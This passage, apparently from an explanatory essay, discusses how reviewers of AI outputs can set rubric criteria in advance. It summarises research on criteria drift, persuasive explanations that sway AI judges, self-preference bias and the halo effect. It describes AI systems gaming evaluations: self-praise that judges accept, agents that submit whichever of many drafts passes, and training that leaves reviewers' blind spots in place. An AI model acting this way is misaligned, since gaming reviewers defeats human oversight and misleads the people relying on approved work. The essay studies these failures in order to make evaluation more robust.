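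Suppose *s* is 0.2, *L* is 10 and *G* is 4. The expected loss from persuasion is then 2.0. If *q*, the chance that the reviewer will find and correct a bad criterion, is 30%, the freedom to change criteria is worth 1.2, so it is better to commit. If *q* is 60%, that freedom is worth 2.4, and committing is a mistake. The two options are equal when *q* is 50%. A reviewer who has judged forty reports on fraud filters probably has a low *q*, while one who is judging a new kind of output may have a high one.

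These figures assume that committing prevents all of the loss from persuasion, but fixed criteria don't stop a reviewer from scoring weak evidence too highly. If half the loss comes from such scoring, committing saves only 1.0, and it becomes the worse choice even when *q* is 30%.

Amador and colleagues also point out that commitment and flexibility no longer conflict if an outsider can verify the new information, because people can then write the response to it into the plan in advance. A colleague who reviews proposed changes to the rubric could provide some of this verification. Suppose, again for illustration, that the colleague blocks 80% of the changes that come from persuasion and 25% of the good corrections. With *q* at 60%, the review prevents 1.6 of the loss and gives up 0.6 of the gain, for a net benefit of 1.0. A rubric that nobody could change would produce a net loss of 0.4.

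### When a lapse feels like learning

Persuaded reviewers believe that they have learned something, whereas smokers can recognise a craving. The reviewer at the payments company reads an argument that one month of data is plenty, finds it convincing, and changes the rule requiring three months, believing it was mistaken. A reviewer who had discovered a real mistake in the rubric would feel and do the same.

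This is a serious problem for soft devices. A private rubric works only if its author feels bad about breaking it, and a reviewer who has been persuaded that the rubric is wrong will feel they are correcting a mistake. In John's terms, the penalty falls to zero just when the reviewer needs it. The reviewer can also misjudge themselves, as the savers did, because it is hard to prepare for an argument you expect to see through.

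Measurement is the other difference that makes review harder, because a reviewer can reinterpret a phrase like "adequate evidence" but a smoker can't reinterpret a urine test.

In some respects, the reviewer has an easier task. The smokers had to hold out for six months, while a reviewer may need to stick to a rubric for only a few hours. Savers default because they lose their jobs or someone falls ill, which rarely stops a reviewer from applying a rule. The high failure rates in the table therefore don't predict how often people reviewing AI outputs will abandon their criteria.

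A time stamp is the simplest way to make a rubric harder to undo. It lets the reviewer, or anyone else, see that the rule changed from three months to one month at 11.40, after the report arrived. But it only makes the change visible, and researchers have often departed from time-stamped preregistrations without saying so.

A second person can refuse a change to the rubric. Odysseus could rely on his sailors because he had blocked their ears with wax, so they never heard the song that made him beg for release. A colleague who holds the rubric and has not read the AI's closing section can play the same role. The reviewer would have to explain why one month is enough, and the colleague could judge that reason without seeing the charts and confident prose. A bad argument may still persuade the colleague, particularly if the reviewer repeats it with conviction.

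A penalty for changing the rubric would make it a hard device. For example, the company could delay any launch by a week if the reviewer relaxes a criterion after seeing the report. The penalty has to be large enough to matter to someone who wants to launch on Monday, and judging by John's savers, people who choose their own penalty will often set it too low. It would also fall on reviewers who relax a criterion for good reasons, just as a savings penalty falls on people who lose their income. To limit this, the company could waive the delay when the colleague agrees that the original criterion was wrong.

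## Can good criteria be written before any output has been seen?

People can write many useful criteria before they see any output, but once they start looking, they usually think of more and change some of the old ones. This is the strongest objection to precommitment, because a reviewer who commits to an incomplete rubric will miss the same faults every time. Revising the rubric can help, but people who look at outputs also adopt criteria that merely fit what they have seen, so a revised rubric isn't always better.

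### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and they asked nine industry practitioners to think aloud while using it. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to settle on a set of checks.

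Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most of it. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should list "Nike" when a tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

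Nine short sessions on an unfamiliar task can't establish Shankar and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Someone who had been extracting names from tweets for a year might already have settled the hashtag question. Participants had also looked through a table of all 100 outputs before they wrote any criteria, so the study didn't test what people could write without seeing any outputs.

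The change from "all" to "most" is still informative because two people openly relaxed a standard after looking at AI outputs, whereas the experiments on persuasion didn't measure people's standards separately. Nobody had argued for the weaker rule, and the two had no launch to worry about, so seeing what the model usually produced seems to have been enough to make them relax it.

One of these two people also had the opposite problem. To stay consistent with their earlier grades, they twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad. A reviewer with a fixed rubric would have to do the same whenever a rule turned out to be wrong.

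### Criteria written before and after

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had previously had help from such professionals. Each participant read three requests to an AI, such as a request for weight-loss advice. For each request, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone. They then read answers from three models and spent about fifteen minutes adding or refining criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

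The experts could write many criteria in advance. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre, and teachers listed the solution methods that a good hint should mention. Once they saw the answers, they focused on other things. The table gives the average number of criteria each dietitian wrote on some of the subjects.

| Subject of the criteria | Before seeing answers | Added or refined afterwards |
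|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| How easy the answer is to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Some of the additions filled gaps. One answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which can be harmful, and a dietitian added a rule against both. Other additions copied features of the answers. One answer began by telling the user that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for them, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should do this "right away". Experts, lay people and models all based criteria on features the answers already had.

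Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Their experiment can't settle the question. Participants saw only three answers to each request, and the interviewers had asked them to refine or add criteria. No group spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing answers, so participants may have added some criteria because they had more time to think. The researchers also didn't test whether the later criteria led to more accurate judgements.

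Copying criteria from the output under review is a particular risk in AI review. If the reviewer at the payments company reads the fraud report, sees that it opens with a clear recommendation, and then adds "opens with a clear recommendation" to the rubric, the report is bound to score well on that criterion. A model trained on human approval will tend to produce outputs with whatever features reviewers like, so criteria chosen this way will often favour it.

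Shankar and colleagues compare the problem to marking students' work, and observe that teachers often update their rubrics as they discover common errors. Szymanski and colleagues make the same comparison but cite the standard advice to write the rubric before reading any work. They recommend that experts do this for AI outputs, then return to look for gaps. A teacher can do both, as long as they re-mark the earlier essays with the updated rubric.

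### Faults that only appear later

The best evidence that fixed criteria miss important things comes from model training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions that each had a human-written rubric. An AI judge checked every answer against every criterion, and the weighted total was the model's reward.

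Rubrics of this kind mostly list what a good answer should contain and leave out many possible faults. One question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks, while one that usefully adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit. Few people would think to forbid self-praise in advance, but Rezaei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, for example by describing their advice as the most relevant, and AI judges often accepted these claims.

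Omitting criteria from a rubric can make its score wrong, however carefully the judge applies the rest. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of every criterion that matters, each scored from 0 to 1. If the rubric omits criteria with a combined weight of 0.2, the total can be wrong by up to 0.2. Rezaei and colleagues derive a similar limit for training, where the possible error in each step is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria.

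Their remedy was to keep adding criteria during training. At each step, a second model compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover, and turned them into new weighted criteria. For comparison, the researchers tried drawing new criteria from single answers. The table gives the results as percentages. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use AI judges to compare a model's answers with those of another model, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

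| Measure | Fixed human rubrics | With criteria from single answers | With criteria from compared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval wins | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval wins, allowing for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard wins | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| GPQA accuracy | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Score on human rubrics for new general questions | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Score on human rubrics for new expert questions | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |

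Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to eight points, the largest being in AlpacaEval wins. Most of that gain disappears after adjusting for length, so it may largely reflect longer answers. The gains in the last two rows are smaller but more convincing, because the human rubrics for the new questions contained none of the added criteria. The model therefore improved even when judged by the original kind of standard.

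Criteria drawn from comparing answers did better on every measure than criteria drawn from single answers. Comparing answers shows how they differ as well as what each one contains. This suggests that reviewers who want to improve a rubric should compare several outputs.

The benefit may be smaller for a human reviewer. A model in training keeps adapting to its rubric, so new faults keep appearing, whereas a finished report stays the same. The second model also had no launch date giving it a reason to favour one answer. The new criteria applied to all the current model's answers to the question, including those that hadn't been used to develop the criteria.

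### Fixed criteria that don't decide

A reviewer can fix every criterion in advance and still leave the verdict open by not setting weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and taking the bus, and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one of them in a few words. The rubric rewards naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and using at most twelve words. If naming two options and mentioning cost count for 35% each and the other two criteria for 15% each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

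Pan and colleagues propose checking for this by working out the result under every set of weights the rubric allows, and treating the verdict as settled only if it is the same under all of them. The fraud report scored 9 for clarity and 4 for evidence, so if clarity has weight *w*, its total is 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*. If the rubric allows clarity to count for 30% to 70%, the total could be from 5.5 to 7.5. With a pass mark of 7, the verdict is open, and a persuasive closing section could decide it. If the rubric caps clarity at 50%, the total can't exceed 6.5 and the report fails. The reviewer doesn't need to know the exact weights in advance, because a limit can be enough.

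When each of two answers is better on a different criterion, AI judges often pick a winner instead of reporting the conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six freely downloadable models the exact scores of two answers on five criteria, and told them not to name a winner if each answer was better on at least one. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Models with reasoning switched on almost never broke the rule in a similar test.

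GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, judged 200 conflicting pairs of answers twice, once in each order. It never named a winner when the instructions forbade it. When the instructions didn't cover conflicts, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgements, and in 119 of those it didn't state the priority behind its choice. Naming a winner isn't necessarily a mistake when the instructions allow it, but nobody can check a priority that the judge doesn't state. Although better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, it can't reveal which priorities the rubric's writer would have chosen.

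Ties cause a similar problem. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers about hydration that both met every item on the rubric. The rubric had no rule for ties, so the AI judge chose the answer it rated as slightly more in line with healthy habits, a criterion it had just added.

Vague wording also leaves decisions open, and clearer wording only partly helps. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI judges apply rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and chat, then had another model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). For medical conversations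 and chat, neither kind of agreement showed an effect by the test the researchers had set in advance.

This is probably because the rewriting model had no information about which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and then some human judgements to decide what those clauses should mean. Two colleagues at the payments company might agree that "adequate evidence" means one month of data, but one month could still be too little.

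Judges can misapply even a precise criterion if its wording is awkward. One medical criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. An AI judge correctly explained that a response had asked such questions and should fail, but then recorded a pass. A hurried human reviewer could make the same mistake. Phrasing the criterion so that "yes" always means something good would make this less likely.

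### Who should write the criteria?

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can write good criteria without seeing the outputs they will judge. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. They kept pairs that were hard to judge, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each pair, working only from the user's request.

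Two people tried to pick the better answer in 100 of these pairs. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would have given 50%. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the test doesn't show how much the human rubrics improved accuracy or how much the Gemini ones reduced it.

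The larger tests with AI judges compared judging with and without a rubric. Seven models picked the better answer between 39% and 57% of the time without a rubric, between 47% and 60% with rubrics they had written themselves, and between 73% and 85% with human-written rubrics. Criteria written from the request alone helped most of these judges be less swayed by length and polish, though the benefit may be smaller in ordinary reviewing because the pairs of answers were unusually misleading.

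Two annotators independently wrote each human rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions and removed anything subjective. The annotators hadn't seen the answers they were writing criteria for, but the team did learn from outputs by trying rubrics out on other models' answers. This partly weakens the objection from criteria drift, because a reviewer can learn from practice outputs and then finalize the rubric before opening the output to be evaluated.

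The model-written rubrics often missed the point of a request. One user asked for code that would translate every possible query from one database language into another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to state this and define what it did cover. The model-written rubric was written as if full coverage were possible, and it required particular libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed full coverage over one that stated its limits. An AI agent that wrote the rubric for its own fraud report could make the same mistake, and the reviewer would then judge the report by a standard that rewards overclaiming.

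Models can write better criteria if they test them. In *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes a criterion and then writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion. It edits that answer to meet the criterion, and an AI judge compares the two versions. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. For a question about which of three numbers is prime, one proposed criterion required at least two separate steps of reasoning. An answer that ruled out the other two numbers in one step was just as good, so the method dropped the criterion. Rubrics built with this check and a related one identified the better answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one pass.

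Yang and colleagues also planted plausible but harmful criteria in standard rubrics for three sets of questions. An AI judge that read the original and altered rubrics identified the better one 72%, 40% and 38% of the time. When it instead compared answers written to satisfy each rubric, the figures rose to 84%, 91% and 73%. A criterion's effect on answers is therefore a better guide to its quality than its wording. Nobody tested this with people, but a human reviewer could use the same method.

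Subject knowledge matters too. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, experts based their standards on professional practice, while lay people focused on whether they could understand and use the answer. For the fraud report, someone who has analysed fraud data should decide how many months are enough. The manager who has to act on the report is a better judge of whether its summary is usable.

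The choice of scorer can change the verdict, whoever writes the criteria. Pan and colleagues used comparisons that four people had each scored for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They applied a strict rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when it was applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it was applied to the average scores of the other three. Part of this gap probably arises because people keep their scores consistent with their overall preference, but it also shows how much people can differ when using the same criteria and rule.

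### Telling learning from rationalisation

Reviewers will sometimes have good reason to change a criterion after seeing an output. Three questions can help them tell a correction from an excuse, although none of these studies tested the questions on reviewers.

A reviewer who wants to add a criterion after seeing an output can ask whether they would have endorsed it beforehand. The dietitian who banned two harmful diets surely would have, and just hadn't thought of those diets. The reviewer who asked for three months of data is less likely to have been happy with one. Ebersole's anagram experiment suggests that memory is unreliable here. A colleague who hasn't seen the output can give a more reliable answer, especially if the reviewer describes the new criterion without revealing which verdict it would change.

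The reviewer can check whether the criterion applies equally to other outputs by using it to rescore earlier work. If one month of data is enough now, the reviewer should reconsider a report they rejected last quarter for covering only six weeks. A reviewer who is unwilling to do so has made an exception for the current report. If there is no earlier work, the reviewer can consider whether one month would be just as acceptable in a report that reached the opposite result and recommended keeping the old filter.

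One test of a change to the criteria is whether it can only help the output pass. A reviewer who learns from outputs should sometimes discover new faults. Adding "checks whether fraud varies by season" could count against a report, but adding "minor errors don't matter in a preliminary report" can only help one. The pattern over many reviews is also informative. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five in a row would all favour acceptance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Such a run wouldn't prove rationalisation, because the original rubric may have been too strict.

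The answers can conflict. The two developers who replaced "all" with "most" could have applied the weaker rule to every tweet, so it treats outputs equally. But the change can only make it easier for an output to pass, and it is unclear whether they would have chosen the weaker rule at the start. The reasonable response is to find out how the names will be used. If a program needs every entry to be a proper noun, "most" isn't good enough, even if the model's outputs rarely meet the stricter rule.

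A clever argument could also satisfy all three questions. Suppose the fraud report includes an argument that clarity should count for more because managers have to act on what they read. The reviewer might well have agreed with that in advance, the rule applies to every report, and it would count against a confusing one. Yet it would favour AI reports almost every time, because they are nearly always clear. The reviewer could test the new weights on old reports that turned out to be wrong. If more of those reports would now pass, the change has made the rubric worse.

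## Can an AI still win undeserved approval when the criteria are fixed?

An AI can still win undeserved approval in two ways. It can persuade the reviewer to score its output too highly on a fixed criterion, or its output can meet every criterion without having the quality the criteria were supposed to detect. Precise yes-or-no criteria leave less room for persuasion, but they also give the AI a clearer target.

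Most of the experiments below tested AI judges, so the results are only tentative evidence about people. People get tired and worry about launches, but they can also open the original data or ask a colleague.

### Length and references as evidence

If an AI persuades the reviewer to raise the fraud report's evidence score from 4 to 7, the report passes even though the rubric stays the same. A criterion such as "well supported" makes this easy because it leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as support.

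In *Plausibility as Failure*, a small study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), three members of the research team scored answers from four chatbots using prewritten questions about criteria such as correctness, relevance and the reliability of sources. They tended to find answers with more references more credible, even if the references were outdated or irrelevant, and longer answers more satisfying. Gemini's answer about bus passengers' rights was 1,551 words long, four times the length of the shortest answer, but it was not correspondingly better, and the evaluators did not always object to the extra length.

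Evaluators also mixed up the criteria. When asked about correctness, they sometimes judged how detailed or recent the answer was. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that evaluators had reduced the long list of criteria to a few overall impressions, such as completeness and clarity. This would make the weights almost useless. A reviewer who scores both clarity and evidence from the same good impression might give 8 for each, and the weighted average would then be 8 whatever the weights.

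In the last round, the evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about errors, and some of the prompts asked about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers considered speculative and misleading. None of the three evaluators reported this.

The study had no comparison group, and two colleagues decided when the evaluators had confused one criterion with another. The study shows that people can drift into judging length and polish even with criteria set in advance, but not how often.

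### Explanations that sway AI judges

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion when AI judges had a single fixed criterion, whether an answer was correct. They gave 14 judges images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Each judge saw the same answers alone and with several kinds of accompanying text, all from the same model.

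The table shows the averages. As before, a lower *c* means a more lenient judge and a higher *d′* means a more sensitive one.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
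| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Explanations made the judges more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The judges accepted more of both, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and did not reflect most of the increase in accepted wrong answers.

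Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, and found that they added nothing. How rhetorical an argument sounded did not correlate with how many wrong answers it got judges to accept. Similarly, Marusich and colleagues found that a neutral explanation influenced people more clearly than a strongly persuasive one. The last two rows of the table suggest that judges do read the text, since filler didn't persuade them and an explanation of something else made them suspicious. They seem to have checked the explanation against the answer more than against the image.

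Judges who had called an answer "definitely incorrect" still accepted it 36–39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after seeing filler. Knowing the right answer protected them only partly. On a set of easy questions that the judges could answer correctly on their own 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

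The better judges were harder to persuade. When the eight open models, all fairly small, saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of images, Luna's share fell by 4 to 6 points, so its resistance may depend on the task.

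Instructions gave the judges partial protection. Ten of them rejected wrong answers 25% more often when told to decide conservatively, and 13% more often when told to answer the question first. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but slightly lowered another's, so a company would need to test it on the judge it uses.

### When more detail made judges suspicious

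In another experiment, detailed accounts of an AI's work had the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI judges to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a limited budget and good service. The judges also saw excerpts from customer reviews. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and one of the excerpts revealed the problem.

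The recommendation came alone or with an account of the steps the AI had supposedly taken. The most elaborate account claimed that the AI had checked the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. Judges still rejected almost every wrong recommendation, nearly always for the right reason. But they also rejected 60% of the correct recommendations that came with a detailed account, compared with 39% of those with no account.

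About 60% of the wrongful rejections included an objection that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. Labelling each excerpt with the restaurant's name eliminated this objection and sharply reduced wrongful rejections. But three of the five judges still rejected more correct work as the accounts became more detailed. The accounts had little effect on the other two judges, both Claude models.

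For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed account prevented about 7 missed errors but caused about 105 needless rejections. It would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least 15 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

The two experiments' results may differ because the evidence was easier to check in one than in the other. A review that complains about an $80 meal plainly contradicts a claim that the restaurant is cheap, but in the other experiment many judges struggled to read the medical scans and charts. Judges may rely on an explanation when they can't verify the answer themselves. If they can verify it, a list of claimed checks may only give them more to doubt. The instructions also differed, since the restaurant judges knew that the assistant was sometimes wrong. Nobody has directly tested whether ease of checking explains the difference, but the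 possibility suggests choosing criteria that the reviewer can check without relying on the AI's account.

### Criteria with yes-or-no answers

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls a criterion "atomic" if it is a single statement that an output either meets or doesn't. The evaluator gives a yes-or-no answer instead of rating how much of a quality the output has.

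The payments reviewer could replace the evidence score with five questions, each worth 2 points:

- Does the comparison cover at least three months?
- Did both filters process the same transactions?
- Does the report count legitimate payments that the new filter blocked?
- Do the figures in the summary match the data?
- Does the new filter win in every month?

Suppose the report deserves a yes on two of the questions, so it scores 4 for evidence, as before. If it scores 9 for clarity, a third yes would raise the total to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.9, just below the pass mark of 7. To pass, the closing section would have to make the reviewer answer two factual questions wrongly, whereas under the original criterion it only had to make the evidence seem worth a 7.

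The reviewer now makes some of the judgements when choosing the questions. Someone still has to decide that three months is enough, but they can do so before the AI has argued for one month. A yes-or-no format doesn't help if the question is vague, such as "Is the evidence adequate?" It also doesn't make people notice a fault they aren't looking for, as the UNESCO example shows.

### A passage for every score

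A reviewer could also have to point to the evidence behind each score. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that makes AI judges do this. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a written rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what counts as evidence. The system records a hash of the result, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the checklist. It then uses the same checklist for every text.
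2. Software splits the text into units such as sentences. For each item on the checklist, the AI judge records 0 if the quality is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and cites its evidence. The system checks that the citation follows the rules.
3. A statistical model converts the results to the scale that human scorers use, based on 200 texts that people have already scored. This corrects for a judge that is harsher or more generous than people are.

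Suppose a judge scores four items about organisation as 2, 2, 1 and 0. The total is 5 of a possible 8 points, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5, or about 4.1, which the system rounds to 4 before the final adjustment.

The table shows how well GPT-4o mini agreed with human scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The second column shows the results of applying only the final adjustment to a simple overall score.

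| Task | Simple overall score | Simple score, adjusted | RULERS without cited evidence | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The full system matched human judgments most closely on all four tasks, although with two other judges it was not the best method for summaries. The cited evidence accounts for only 0.02 to 0.05 of the improvement, about as much as the statistical uncertainty. On the two essay tasks, the rest of the system produced most of the gain over the adjusted simple score.

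Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores and did not test texts designed to persuade the judge. If the human scorers overrated polished writing, a system that matched their scores more closely could overrate it too.

Checking a citation also shows only that the passage exists. The fraud report contains the claim that one month of data is plenty, and a judge could cite that claim to support a high score. The rule therefore needs to specify where evidence may come from. If the payments reviewer may cite only the data and the method, the AI's argument about its own evidence no longer counts.

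### Scoring criteria separately

Teachers who like an essay's style may also give it a generous mark for its argument. Researchers call this spill-over between scores the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether this effect shrinks when AI judges score each criterion separately.

The essays were written as practice for a Brazilian school-leaving exam that has five criteria. To measure spill-over, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the differences in scores explained by essay quality, judge harshness and criterion difficulty. The remaining differences should be uncorrelated across criteria if judges treat the criteria independently. When six inexpensive judges scored all five criteria at once, the median correlation was 0.31. When they scored each criterion in a separate request, the median fell to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six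 judges.

This exploratory test was added after the main study and did not show that the separate scores were more accurate. Spill-over is also not specific to AI. When trained people and AI judges scored the same English essays, the people showed at least as much of it in most comparisons, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the statistical method.

The method is harder to apply to people because they remember what they have read. A reviewer who has enjoyed the fraud report's summary can't forget it before scoring the evidence. Giving the data and method to a colleague who hasn't read the summary would be more like making a separate request.

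Merely naming several criteria in one request seems to do little. Cai and colleagues asked five judges to consider correctness, agreement with the image and the quality of the explanation together. When wrong answers came with plain explanations, the judges rejected 35.3% of them under this instruction and 33.6% under the old one, a difference of less than one answer per judge. Explanations lowered the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points instead of 12.8, but partly because the judges rejected fewer wrong answers under the new instruction even without explanations.

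### Judges that favour their own work

An AI judge may be too generous to its own model's outputs even when each criterion has an objective answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that software could check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a particular test. They counted how often a judge marked failed criteria as met.

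On programming tasks, eight of the 12 judges made this mistake clearly more often with their own programs than with those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make it with its own programs. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because it is a ratio of two error rates and GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall. On simple writing instructions, 11 judges favoured their own work, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

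Favouritism may not be the only cause. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program is likely to repeat the mistake when judging the program. Either way, bad work gets through and the judge can't identify why it is bad.

A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Scoring one criterion at a time slightly increased self-preference here, although it had reduced spill-over in the essay study. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. The company could avoid much of the problem by choosing a judge other than the model that wrote the fraud report or a close relative of that model.

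The choice of judge also affects how hard a fixed pass mark is to reach. In the essay study, 12 judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their scores correlated about equally well with human ones. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A team that could choose its judge after seeing the scores could pass a weak report without changing the rubric. When an AI does the scoring, the reviewer has to fix the model and its version along with the criteria.

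### When the rubric becomes the target

Even when the reviewer resists every argument and answers every question correctly, the AI can still win undeserved approval if its developers trained it on similar criteria, or if it can try many drafts against the rubric.

Most criteria are signs of quality rather than quality itself. For example, a limitations section is a reasonable criterion because careful analysts tend to discuss the limits of their data. But a writer who knows that the section earns points can add one to a careless report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

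An agent can greatly weaken a fixed rubric just by writing many drafts and submitting one that passes. Suppose an agent can produce sound reports on half of its tasks, and each sound report has a 90% chance of passing the rubric. On the other half, it can produce only bad reports, which each have a 5% chance of passing. If the agent submits its first draft for every task, about 5% of the reports the reviewer accepts will be bad. If it instead writes 20 independent drafts per task and submits one that passes, it will nearly always get a sound report accepted on the first half, but it will also get a bad report accepted on 64% of the second half (1 − 0.95²⁰). About 39% of accepted reports will then be bad, even though the reviewer applied the same rubric correctly in both cases and the agent need not have intended to deceive anyone.

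Training can have the same effect on every later output because it favours whatever features earn more reward, as Shapira and colleagues showed. The results from Cai and colleagues indicate how strong this incentive could be if a developer used such judges to provide the reward. Without explanations, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones, a difference of 19.1 percentage points. Adding a plain justification to wrong answers raised their acceptance rate by 12.7 points, two-thirds as much. Writing a justification is usually easier than solving a hard problem. This comparison is calculated from the judges' verdicts, and the researchers did not train a model on them.

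Experiments that did train models have found related problems. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programs could pass the few tests that people wrote and still be wrong, although the critics' doubts about that training apply here too. Rezaei and colleagues kept adding criteria during training partly because a fixed rubric can miss tricks such as self-praise. Under fixed criteria, a model's score can keep rising after its outputs have stopped improving.

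Hong and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for RULERS, because people who learn how a transparent and standardised judge awards points can tailor their writing to score well. The features that protect a rubric from persuasion can therefore make it easier to game. For example, a reviewer who holds firmly to "at least three months of data" may receive a report with three months of badly chosen data.

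### The errors that remain

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. An error lowers the model's reward only if reviewers notice it, so training makes noticed errors rarer without discouraging the ones they overlook.

Suppose an AI's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Suppose also that each round of training eliminates the share of each kind that reviewers catch.

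| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After one round | 10 | 40 | 32% | 34 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 32 | 24% | 26 |

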